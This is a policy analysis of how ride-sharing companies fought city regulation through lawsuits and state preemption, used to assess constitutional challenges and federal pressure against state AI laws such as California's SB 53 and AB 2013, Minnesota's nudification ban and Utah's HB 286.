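In March 2014 Seattle's council passed the city's first ride-sharing rule, which limited each company to 150 drivers on the road at any time. Uber, Lyft and Sidecar spent more than $1.5 million collecting signatures for a referendum on the rule. The petition led the city to negotiate a replacement without the cap.

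In 2015 the council unanimously passed an ordinance that let drivers bargain collectively with the companies, the first law of its kind in the country. Federal labour law gives that right to employees but not to independent contractors. Antitrust law also treats each contractor as a separate business, so contractors who agree on what to charge can look like a price-fixing cartel.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sued Seattle on 3 March 2016, and a judge dismissed the case that August because the Chamber lacked standing. It sued again, this time with an Uber subsidiary. Judge Robert Lasnik blocked the ordinance with a preliminary injunction, which he left in place temporarily when he dismissed the case in August 2017. Later that month he dismissed a separate suit by several drivers, as SCC Insight's *City wins another Uber lawsuit, collective bargaining cleared to move forward* (2017) reported.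 Although Seattle had won three dismissals, the ordinance still did not operate, because the challengers obtained another injunction in September while they appealed.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and the Federal Trade Commission* (2017) supported the challengers in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The federal government now similarly supports challengers in AI cases.

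On 11 May 2018, that court allowed the antitrust claims against Seattle to go ahead. A city is exempt from federal antitrust law when it carries out a policy that its state has clearly adopted and actively supervises, and the judges unanimously held that Washington State had done neither. The court rejected the other main claim, that federal labour law preempted the ordinance. OnLabor, a labour law blog, pointed out that state governments could still authorise such bargaining themselves.

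In 2019 the city removed pay from the subjects that drivers could bargain over, and it went on to regulate driver pay directly through a package called Fare Share. That probably avoided most of the antitrust problem, since a pay rule set by the city does not depend on drivers agreeing among themselves. Uber and Lyft objected to parts of the package but did not fight it, according to GeekWire. On 10 April 2020 the parties agreed to end the lawsuit. Each side paid its own legal fees, and the Chamber kept the right to sue again.

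The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says that its litigation blocked the ordinance for more than four years and that the city never put it into effect. The challengers succeeded through an injunction and an appeal, not a threat. Seattle defended the ordinance throughout and eventually regulated pay by other means.

In 2017 the companies also lobbied for a Washington state bill that would have preempted local rules and made drivers contractors, but it died in the state Senate. The state later passed a company-backed law on drivers' status, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger labour protections.

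### New York City: the rules mostly survived

New York's first attempt to cap ride-sharing vehicles, in 2015, ended much as Seattle's did. Uber ran a television advertisement against it and added a "De Blasio's Uber" feature to its app, named after the mayor, which showed riders 25-minute waits. The mayor's administration dropped the plan that July.

The council passed a cap on new vehicle licences in August 2018. A few months later the city's taxi regulator set a minimum rate of pay for drivers, worth a little over $17 an hour after expenses. This time Lyft and a smaller rival, Juno, challenged the pay rule in court, and Uber challenged the cap. Judges sided with the city in both cases in 2019, and both rules stayed in force. Uber also challenged a limit on how long drivers could cruise without a passenger, and a judge struck it down in December 2019.

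The companies had fewer alternatives to a lawsuit in New York City. A threat to leave was hard to believe because the city is an unusually lucrative market. Lobbying the state had not solved their problem either. Uber spent $1.8 million on lobbying in New York State in the first half of 2017, more than any other group, to pass a statewide law. But that law let New York City keep its own authority, according to Mobility Lab's *Uber and Lyft are lobbying states to prohibit local regulation* (2018).

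In these three cities, the companies or their allies sued only where state legislators had left the city's power to regulate intact. Three cities are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a lawsuit challenges one ordinance, while a preemption law also blocks later ones. The tobacco industry also used lawsuits and preemption partly as substitutes for each other.

### How many states preempted local rules

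Colorado passed the first statewide ride-sharing law in 2014. By June 2017, 48 states and the District of Columbia had some kind of ride-sharing law, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation*. Some of those laws dealt only with insurance, so the number that stopped cities from regulating is lower. A later tally by Racabi, a labour law professor at Cornell, found that the total was still rising slowly.

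| Date | States preempting local ride-sharing rules | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 33 expressly, and 7 more in part | Texas A&M Transportation Institute, as reported by Mobility Lab |
| January 2018 | 41, wholly or partly, expressly or by implication | Borkholder and colleagues |
| After mid-2018 | 42 | Racabi |

The counts are similar, even though one comes from critics of the companies. They are also far higher than the 18 states that preempted local smoking rules at the end of 2001.

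Some of these laws leave cities with power over ride-sharing. Philadelphia, Baltimore and Las Vegas kept some authority, as New York City did. Alaska and Alabama let local governments ban ride-sharing but not regulate it. Illinois lets cities be stricter than the state but not less strict.

An Oregon bill that would have overridden Portland's rules failed because The New York Times revealed that Uber used a program called Greyball to identify city inspectors and deny them rides. Portland's audit found that Uber had tagged 16 officials' accounts and refused 29 ride requests from enforcement officers.

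### The companies' case for uniform state rules

Uber and Lyft argued that having different rules in every city raised costs and limited what they could offer drivers and riders. The argument is stronger for this industry than for many others, because a single trip can cross several city limits. California drivers could need a separate business licence for each place they drove in until the state made one licence enough. Mobility Lab, which opposes preemption, called that change common sense. It also acknowledged that state laws had filled an insurance gap, since ride-sharing cars fell between personal and commercial policies. *For Fairness and Innovation, Apply Same Rules to Taxis, Ride-Shares*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that a Texas law would end the city-by-city fights that had made the companies leave Austin and San Antonio.

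Borkholder and colleagues replied that businesses adapt to local differences all the time, and that a company able to change its prices every three minutes can cope with a few sets of rules. Their reply is incomplete, because changing a price in software is easier than fingerprinting thousands of drivers.

Uniform rules need not be weak. Texas could have ended the patchwork of city rules by requiring fingerprint checks statewide. The companies wanted uniformity on their terms, and the contractor clause in HB 100 didn't resolve any difference between cities, because no city had been setting drivers' employment status. The Mercatus Center itself wanted taxis to get the same treatment as ride-sharing companies. The University Transportation Research Center's *Mobilizing for Fair Regulation & Competition with Transportation Network Companies (TNCs)* (2026) still describes taxis and limousines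 as working under strict local rules.

### How much the lawsuits mattered

*Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018), the most thorough academic account, attributes Uber's regulatory success mainly to politics. It found that Uber first disregarded the existing rules successfully, then largely got the new rules it wanted, often by mobilising large numbers of customers and drivers to lobby cities and states. It discusses courts mainly as the place where lawyers took up drivers' complaints about their working conditions, so far without success.

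Borkholder and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from lobbying records, emails between companies and officials, and interviews with legislators. Their report probably overstates how aggressive the companies were in general, because its sponsors campaign for drivers' rights and it covers six states chosen partly for how active the companies had been there. But that bias makes the near-absence of lawsuit threats more informative, since researchers who were looking for intimidation and had read the correspondence would have had every reason to report a letter threatening to sue.

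Neither study can show that the tactics caused the laws. Uber's service was popular, and many officials may have wanted to accommodate it even without pressure. *Uber Über Regulation*, a study of the 40 largest American cities, found that regulators approved ride-sharing in 31 of them and seemed to prefer the new companies to the taxi companies.

Ride-sharing is therefore weak evidence that threatening to sue deters regulation, and much better evidence about threats to leave, customer campaigns and state preemption. The strongest support for litigation comes from Seattle, where a lawsuit kept an ordinance from operating for four years. Even there, the city didn't retreat when the Chamber sued. It changed course because of the injunctions and the 2018 ruling.

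Seattle and New York may still be a better guide to state AI laws than Austin. The Texas legislature could override Austin's rules with a single act, but only Congress can do that to a state's laws, and it has not yet done so for AI. If companies sue mainly where they cannot get preemption, AI companies have more reason to sue than Uber had in Texas. Seattle and New York both kept regulating after they were sued, but they are large cities with their own lawyers, so their experience is weak evidence of how a small government would have responded.

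## The constitutional claims against state AI laws and how courts have received them

Because Congress has not overridden state AI laws, a company that wants to stop one has to convince a judge that it is unlawful. Challengers can make six main claims: free speech, interstate commerce, preemption, Section 230 (a federal law that protects websites from liability for what users post), equal protection and vagueness. Most rulings have concerned free speech. That claim has worked best against limits on what AI systems produce and has so far failed against a duty to publish facts about those systems.

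### Limits on what AI systems may produce

In a First Amendment case, a judge first decides how strictly to examine the law, and that choice often settles the outcome.

- **Strict scrutiny** applies to a law that targets speech because of its content. The state must have a compelling interest and must restrict no more speech than it needs to.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to a law that affects speech but is neutral about content. The state needs a substantial interest and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.
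- **Rational basis review** asks only whether the law is a reasonable way to pursue a legitimate aim. States nearly always pass this test.

California lost under strict scrutiny in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, posted a fake campaign advertisement in July 2024 with an AI-generated imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. That September the governor signed two laws on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued the same day. One of them, AB 2839, let people sue over materially deceptive election content distributed around the time of a vote. Judge John Mendez blocked most of it about two weeks later and struck it down in August 2025. He reasoned that the state could answer false videos with true information instead of punishing them. The law exempted labelled parody, but the required label would have filled the whole screen of Kohls's video.

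Kohls also challenged a 2023 Minnesota law that makes it a crime to spread some deepfakes within 90 days before an election. On 9 February 2026, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, ruled against his request for a preliminary injunction, although the case continues, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). The state has since cited that decision for the rule that even a free speech plaintiff must clearly show likely irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not repair later.

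Minnesota's ban on nudification software raises a harder free speech question than the election laws do, because much of what it covers has no constitutional protection. The statute applies when software alters or generates an image to show an intimate part that the original did not show, and the result is realistic enough that a reasonable person would think the intimate part belonged to the identifiable person pictured. The maximum penalty of $500,000 applies to each unlawful access, download or use, according to Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI’s Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*. The penalty applies whether or not the company knew about the image.

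xAI brought a facial challenge, which means it argued that the law is invalid as written and not merely as applied to xAI. The Supreme Court made such challenges difficult in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Child sexual abuse images and obscenity count on the state's side, so xAI needs many examples of lawful edits that the ban would punish. Its lawyer told the court that the company would be liable for letting users nudify themselves, and that the law had no exception for consent, art or parody. The Justice Department added an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which could count because the state's definition of an intimate part includes a breast, according to The Next Web.

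The state set out its defence in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It made four arguments, each of which assumes that the previous one has failed:

1. xAI cannot assert its users' free speech rights, because it says it bans the very users who would want to make these images.
2. xAI has no speech of its own at stake, because offering an image tool is conduct. The state compared it to selling lock picks, an analogy from a 2024 appeals court decision on software for breaking copyright locks.
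3. The law is neutral about content, because it regulates a software feature and not the ideas in a picture.
4. The law passes intermediate scrutiny, because xAI concedes that the state has a legitimate interest, and victims can do little once an image has spread.

The third argument looks the weakest. Deciding whether a company broke the nudification ban requires looking at what the image depicts, which is the usual sign of a content-based rule. If a judge applied strict scrutiny, the ban's lack of a consent exception would become the main problem. Minnesota's highest court upheld the state's revenge porn law under strict scrutiny in 2020, but that law applies only when the person shown did not consent. xAI's lawyer accepted that the state could fix the nudification ban by focusing it on consent and distribution and by protecting platforms that act in good faith.

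None of these arguments has decided the case so far. Judge Donovan Frank refused the preliminary injunction on 4 September 2026, mainly because of xAI's delay. He called the constitutional issues "complex", according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, quotes the ruling's finding that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". Only one of the 198 legislators who voted on the bill opposed it.

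The delay was avoidable, because a company that sues early can get a ruling before a law takes effect. Challengers to a Minnesota ban on prediction markets, also due to take effect on 1 August, had all sued by 3 June, and a judge ruled on 27 July. Waiting until the last week puts more pressure on the state, but it also gives the judge a reason to doubt that the harm is urgent.

*xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal* (Miller, 2026) reports that Frank refused a second time to block the law, this time while xAI appealed. The Eighth Circuit then granted xAI's request on 2 October in one sentence, without explanation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). No later ruling in the case had been reported by early December.

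The order stopped Minnesota from using its law after two months, but it is difficult to interpret. Earlier in 2026 the same court had reversed an injunction in another free speech case solely because the challengers had not shown irreparable harm, even though the trial judge thought they would probably win. The judges who ruled for xAI may have seen a serious First Amendment problem, or may have wanted to keep things as they were while they considered whether there was one.

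### Duties to publish information

Compelling a company to speak can violate the First Amendment just as silencing it can, but states have more freedom to make businesses disclose facts. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, judges generally apply something close to rational basis review when a law requires a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. To get stricter review, a challenger has to show that the required disclosure is not purely factual and uncontroversial, or that *Zauderer* does not apply for another reason.

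xAI tried both routes against California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. Developers must describe such things as where the data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it included copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explained that the company wanted courts to confine *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. It also suggested that the law was partly about bias in AI, which is a controversial subject. Sokhansanj pointed out that the statute does not ask developers to report on bias.

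xAI also made a property claim. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without compensation, and trade secrets can count as property if their owner reasonably expected to keep them confidential. AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, before the law existed, which helps xAI. But the claim works only if the law forces a company to reveal something that is both secret and valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries, and both were general enough to suggest that it does not.

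Judge Jesus Bernal refused an injunction in March 2026 because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. *When Courts Become the Regulator*, a law firm article on Mondaq, cautions that he did not rule the law constitutional. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, Bernal considered the summaries the law requires factual and uncontroversial, and noted that other developers had disclosed similar information without damaging leaks. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

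If the Ninth Circuit confined *Zauderer* to advertising, the effects would extend beyond training data. The safety protocols that SB 53 requires companies to publish would face a stricter test, as would disclosure rules in finance and public health. Outside groups have filed briefs defending the law, including the Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The institute argues that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. Its support is notable because free speech groups often side with the challengers in such cases.

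Even if xAI loses the appeal, a challenger could argue that safety frameworks differ from data summaries, because a list of datasets is factual while a framework has to explain how a company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, which involves judgement. The Ninth Circuit has been wary of forcing companies to give their judgements. In a 2024 case that NetChoice brought, it held that California probably could not make online businesses write reports on whether their services exposed children to harmful content. More recently, it let the state require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

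The risk reports in the climate case are the closest match to a safety framework, which is a bad sign for states. Two differences help SB 53. The reports in the 2024 ruling covered mostly lawful speech and so gave companies an incentive to censor it, while a framework covers dangers such as help in making weapons. Frontier developers also already publish frameworks voluntarily, so they will struggle to show a heavy burden. But a company's choice to publish does not give the state power to require publication.

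Property claims against safety frameworks are weaker than the one against AB 2013 because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, and the state must leave them out of its own public reports. Sokhansanj called these provisions a safety valve and acknowledged that they may make the disclosures less informative.

Mandatory warnings are more vulnerable to compelled-speech claims than safety frameworks are, because the government writes the warnings, while frontier developers write their own frameworks. NetChoice is challenging California's mental health labels for social media, arguing that the state cannot force services to "act as a mouthpiece", according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. The law firm Akerman compared Illinois SB 315 to federal securities law, because SB 315 requires companies to publish information for the public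 to judge, without deciding which models or outputs are good.

### Interstate commerce after *National Pork Producers v. Ross*

The Supreme Court made the dormant Commerce Clause much less useful for challenging state AI laws in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The clause limits the burdens that states can place on interstate commerce, which matters to AI companies because they sell the same model nationwide, so one state's rule can affect what they do everywhere. In *Ross*, California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the affected farms were in other states, and the producers said the rule would force them to change how they raised pigs nationwide. The Court rejected their challenge because a state law does not violate the clause just by affecting business elsewhere. The main question is whether the state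 is favouring its own businesses over those from other states.

Frontier safety laws do not favour local companies. Most leading developers are headquartered in California, so SB 53 falls heavily on the state's own firms. Bullock noted that even people who make the commerce argument usually concede that the laws they object to do not discriminate.

Opponents of state AI laws rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down a law that doesn't discriminate against out-of-state businesses if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In that case, Arizona had required a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state, mainly to protect the reputation of Arizona growers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that proposals such as the RAISE Act fail this test because they are unlikely to make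 anyone much safer. Bullock replied that this is a disagreement about policy, which *Ross* leaves to elected legislators, and that the *Pike* opinion distinguished safety rules from the cantaloupe rule.

Bullock's prediction that the best-known frontier laws would survive is persuasive, but courts could still accept the claim. Six of the nine justices in *Ross* declined to abandon the balancing test, and lower courts still strike down laws that control transactions in other states. In June 2025 the Eighth Circuit kept Minnesota's ban on certain generic drug price increases on hold because the law probably regulated sales "wholly outside of Minnesota", according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Upholds Pause on Minnesota Generic Drug Law* (2025).

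California's pork law regulated pork sold in California, while Minnesota's drug law tried to regulate sales between companies elsewhere. A state that sets conditions for offering an AI model to its residents is in roughly California's position. A state that regulated how a company trains a model elsewhere, whether or not anyone in the regulating state could use it, would be closer to Minnesota's position and at greater legal risk. Audits and duties of care carry more of this risk than publication rules because they cost more and may affect the whole development process.

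### Preemption without a federal AI statute

A challenger who argues implied preemption must identify a federal law that conflicts with the state's rule or leaves no room for it. A conflict exists if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state law interferes with Congress's goals. Implied preemption is difficult to show when Congress has passed no general AI law.

The December 2025 executive order does not itself override state AI laws. The Constitution, federal statutes and treaties take precedence over state law, and regulations can too when an agency issues them under power delegated by Congress. An executive order is mainly an instruction from the president to federal officials. It can sometimes displace state law if it uses power delegated by Congress, but Congress has given the president no such power over state AI rules. The order therefore told officials to look for ways to challenge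 state laws.

It also told two agencies to consider taking action. By June 2026 neither had done so, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group. The Federal Communications Commission was waiting for a Commerce Department review before considering a national reporting standard, and the Federal Trade Commission was more than two months late with a statement on how its deception law applies to AI. Even if published, that statement would mostly give the commission's interpretation of an existing law, and judges could disagree with it.

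The Justice Department objected that Minnesota's ban goes further than the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 federal law that gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images after a victim reports them. But a state law can go further than a federal one without conflicting with it. A company can comply with both by blocking the images in Minnesota and removing reported ones everywhere. The department also cited the administration's executive orders in favour of a single national standard, but these express the president's policy and cannot override Minnesota's law.

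Companies affected by a state law can raise preemption without waiting for the government. None had brought such a suit against the most prominent AI laws by December 2025, which Bullock took as a sign that the task force would have few strong arguments. A federal AI statute would change this immediately.

### Section 230 and generated content

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider" and overrides inconsistent state laws. The second California law challenged in *Kohls v. Bonta*, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election material. The social media company X joined the case, and in August 2025 Judge Mendez ruled that Section 230 blocked the law because it would make platforms responsible for what their users posted.

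Section 230's protection is doubtful when a company's own model produces the content. The law does not cover material that a company is responsible for creating, even in part, and a chatbot composes its replies. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said it does not protect generative AI. Courts have decided little on the question.

Relying on Section 230 can also undercut a free speech claim. To use it, a company has to say that its users create the output, but to claim a First Amendment right of its own, it is better off saying that the output, or the model, is its own expression. xAI has faced this problem. Its Colorado suit described developing a model as expressive, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. In Minnesota, it described the pictures as created by users, and the state used that wording to argue that xAI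 was not speaking at all. xAI's Minnesota complaint relies only on the First Amendment, according to AI Challenge Watch's case summary.

Section 230 poses almost no threat to frontier safety laws, because a duty to publish a framework, report an incident or hire an auditor does not make a developer liable as the publisher of someone else's words.

### Equal protection and vagueness

Equal protection claims succeed mainly against laws that sort people by race, sex or a similar trait. The Justice Department brought one against Colorado's AI Act, whose ban on algorithmic discrimination exempted tools that promote diversity, according to LexisNexis (2026). Frontier AI laws sort companies by size or by the computing power they use, and a judge would ask only whether that distinction was reasonable. The tobacco industry won none of its equal protection claims of that kind against towns.

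A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it as they like. Courts demand more precision from criminal laws and laws that restrict speech than from civil rules for businesses. AB 2013 does not specify how detailed a "high-level summary" must be, which gave xAI a basis for arguing that the law was vague. Bernal rejected the argument, remarking that xAI had itself used the disputed terms throughout its filings, according to AI CERTs.

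The vagueness claim could do more damage to a broad duty of care. A company told to take "reasonable care" against catastrophic harm may fairly ask what that involves, since the industry has few settled standards. The state's best reply is that juries have applied the same phrase in negligence cases for well over a century. Audit rules have a similar problem if they don't specify a standard to audit against. NetChoice objected to Illinois SB 315 partly on this ground.

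Vagueness is also the easiest defect to repair, because a legislature can add a definition or an attorney general can issue guidance. In a facial challenge, a federal court must consider any narrower reading that a state court or enforcement agency has offered.

### How exposed each kind of rule is

The ratings below are estimates because no court has compared these rules with one another and most of the rulings so far are on preliminary injunctions. The first rating could change when the Ninth Circuit decides the AB 2013 appeal.

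| Kind of rule | Most dangerous claim | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | Compelled speech | Low to moderate |
| Independent audits | Vagueness, or the cost to interstate commerce | Low |
| Duties of care | Vagueness, plus free speech if the harm comes from what a system says | Moderate |
| Bans on outputs | Content-based restriction of speech | High |

Audit requirements rank below requirements to publish frameworks in constitutional risk because a company can largely satisfy an audit rule by opening its records to an auditor, without telling the public anything. The risk would increase if the company had to publish the auditor's conclusions in its own name. No court has ruled on an AI audit requirement, so this rating has the least evidence behind it.

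How vulnerable a duty of care is to a constitutional challenge depends on the harm it covers. A duty to prevent a model from helping someone build a weapon resembles ordinary product safety law, but a duty to prevent a chatbot from upsetting its users depends on what the chatbot says and would probably face a free speech challenge like the one against Minnesota. A company could still lose such a challenge. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit over a teenager's death to proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, treating its app as a product for liability purposes.

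Bans on AI outputs also differ in how vulnerable they are to First Amendment challenges. A ban limited to child sexual abuse images would be fairly safe, because the First Amendment doesn't protect that material. Bans on deceptive political content are the most vulnerable, because political speech gets the strongest protection and judges distrust officials who decide what is misleading.

### No lawsuits over the frontier safety laws

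As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois SB 315. The lack of a lawsuit is most informative for SB 53 because that law has been in force since January. xAI, a frontier developer subject to SB 53, sued in the last days of 2025 to stop California's training data law, which took effect the same day as SB 53, but it did not challenge SB 53.

Developers may not have sued over SB 53 because the law costs them little. A company would also attract bad publicity by suing to avoid describing how it prevents disasters. Companies may instead be waiting for the AB 2013 appeal, which could give them a stronger compelled speech argument without the expense of a second case.

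The lack of suits over New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 is much weaker evidence, because neither law takes effect until the start of 2027. xAI filed its California suit three days before the law took effect and its Minnesota suit five days before. If it or another company follows the same timetable, a challenge to either law would be filed in the last week of December 2026.

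## Federal pressure on state AI bills since December 2025

President Trump began a federal campaign against state AI regulation on 11 December 2025 by signing Executive Order 14365. The order calls for lawsuits against states, conditions on federal grants, new agency policies and a preemption statute. Much of it did not take effect on schedule, but state legislators still dropped bills. A Utah bill similar to California's SB 53 died in early 2026, soon after the White House objected to it in a single sentence as part of the campaign. Nobody had sued over the Utah bill, and nobody has sued California over SB 53.

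### What the order told each agency to do

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), assigns tasks to several parts of the government. Some of these tasks were due within 90 days, by 11 March 2026.

| Body | Task | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | Set up on 9 January 2026 |
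| Commerce Department | Publish a review of state AI laws that names the "onerous" ones | Not out by 22 June |
| Commerce Department | Make states with onerous laws ineligible for part of their BEAD broadband grants | Not out by 30 September |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override state ones | Waiting for the Commerce review |
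| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when federal law on deceptive business practices overrides state rules on AI outputs | Draft released for comment in July |
| White House advisers | Recommend a preemption law to Congress | Four-page framework released in March |

The order also told agencies to see whether they could attach similar conditions to other grants.

The Attorney General's January memorandum let the AI Litigation Task Force argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is "otherwise unlawful". LawAI, a legal research institute, observed that this last phrase, which also appears in the order, covers any legal theory the Department of Justice can come up with. The memorandum also requires the task force to consult four White House advisers, including the president's AI adviser, about which state laws to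 challenge, so the choice of targets is partly political.

Other parts of the plan depend on the Commerce review. The funding condition applies to states whose laws Commerce names, and the Federal Communications Commission's 90 days start only when Commerce names them. The order requires the list to include, at a minimum, laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that would violate the Constitution. Commerce could try to put SB 53 in the second group, although no court has found that requiring companies to publish a safety framework violates the First Amendment.

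The Federal Trade Commission's task rests on an unusual argument for preempting state law. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, so if a state requires a company to change a model's accurate answers and the commission treats the changed answers as deceptive, the company cannot obey both governments and the state law has to give way. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes a draft that would target companies that distort outputs towards undisclosed objectives, including ideological ones. The limit to undisclosed objectives weakens the preemption argument, because a company could tell its users about the adjustment and comply with both laws. The argument also has little bearing on frontier safety laws, which do not tell a model how to answer. The main example given for it was Colorado's original AI Act, which the state had already replaced.

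### Whether the list and the funding rules came out

Sources disagree about whether the Commerce Department published its list of onerous state AI laws in March, but the evidence that it did not is much stronger. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found on 24 April that Commerce had neither completed nor announced the review. A White House official told Axios to expect more progress in the weeks ahead, which would be a strange reply if the list were already public. On 22 June a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation still described the list as unpublished. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* reports that the department published it on 11 March and named Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53 as onerous, but the entry probably mistook the deadline for the publication date.

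The broadband rules took longer still. In 2021 Congress created BEAD, a programme of more than $42 billion to bring fast internet to places without it. After the administration rewrote the bidding rules in 2025, building the networks cost much less than expected, leaving about $21 billion. The original rules let states spend leftover money on related purposes such as telehealth, cybersecurity and workforce training. The executive order threatens only this leftover money, known as non-deployment funds, not the grants for building networks.

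The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, postponed its guidance days before the March deadline. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported that the agency wanted to review the many comments it had received and hear again from state officials. NTIA's chief of staff had said in February that the agency was trying to narrow the definition of an onerous law.

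On 3 September NTIA finally published a notice, but it covered only a new round of bidding to connect homes and businesses that the main round had missed. Other uses of the money would have to wait until the agency knew what that round would cost, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). One outside estimate put the cost at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion. States were still waiting on 30 September, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

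The new round could take 97 days to settle the list of locations, 90 days for bidding and another 90 for federal approval. If each step uses its full time, the round ends around June 2027, after most state legislatures have finished their main sessions for the year. States could therefore face the funding threat through a second year of AI bills without NTIA ever saying which laws would trigger it.

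NTIA has held up leftover BEAD funds for every state, whatever its AI laws, so no state has yet obtained its share by dropping a bill. In December 2025, 164 state legislators urged Commerce to release all the BEAD money their states expected, according to StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*.

### What the task force has filed

The Justice Department has taken part in two lawsuits against state AI laws, both filed by xAI. In April 2026 it joined the suit over Colorado's AI Act, and in August it filed a statement of interest in the Minnesota nudification case. The task force does not appear to have sued any state on its own over an AI law.

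One explanation is that the strongest claims are about free speech, and those normally have to come from the company or person whose speech the state restricts, so the federal government needs a company willing to sue. The claims it can most naturally bring itself are preemption, which is weak without a federal AI statute, and interstate commerce, which is weak after the Supreme Court's pork ruling. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom, who wrote the Washington Legal Foundation commentary, similarly argued that the department would find cases harder to win without a private plaintiff like xAI. He also thought the administration had shifted its attention to Congress.

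In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force. (A September order from the president tells agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) According to an internal memo of 13 October, the new group will absorb the AI Litigation Task Force (Stanciuc, 2026, *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*). It will also lead the prosecution of criminals and foreign states that use AI, for example to commit fraud.

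After the merger, the lawyers have less reason to look for state laws to challenge than they did in the January unit, because the new group can fill its time with fraud cases. The work against states still has a senior sponsor, however, because one of the group's two leaders is the Associate Attorney General, whose office held the vice-chair's position in the January unit. The department has not said how many staff the group will have.

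### Utah: a one-sentence memo

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House of Representatives and a former Google employee, sponsored HB 286. The bill would have required frontier AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans, and would have protected employees who reported safety concerns. A House committee approved it unanimously.

White House officials then spoke to Fiefia several times over two weeks and urged him to drop the bill. They offered no changes that would make it acceptable, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop*. On 12 February 2026 the White House sent a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to the Republican majority leader of the state Senate. Apart from its heading, the memo consists of one sentence, which calls HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". It does not mention a legal defect, a lawsuit or broadband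 money.

Days later the majority leader of the Utah House, Casey Snider, moved to "circle" the bill, or set it aside during debate. It never received a final vote. The speaker, Mike Schultz, said legislators would keep studying it and that he understood the administration's concerns, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*. Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year, and about three weeks remained when the memo arrived, so a bill that was set aside could easily run out of time.

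This was party pressure. Fiefia told NPR that officials "basically mentioned that they're opposed to the bill", and that the memo wasn't a "huge shocker" after the earlier conversations. In his public statement, he thanked the White House for its engagement and acknowledged that they "did not fully align on the path forward".

There is good evidence that the memo led the House to stop work on the bill. The committee had supported the bill unanimously, the memo came from the president's office, and the House stopped within days. Still, a committee vote is easier to win than a floor vote, and some members may have had their own doubts that the memo allowed them to act on.

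Utah's HB 286 resembled California's SB 53 so closely that Axios called it an echo of that law. The White House did not need a legal argument in Utah because the legislators it wanted to persuade were from the president's party. A similar White House memo to California's Democratic leaders would probably have helped SB 53's supporters.

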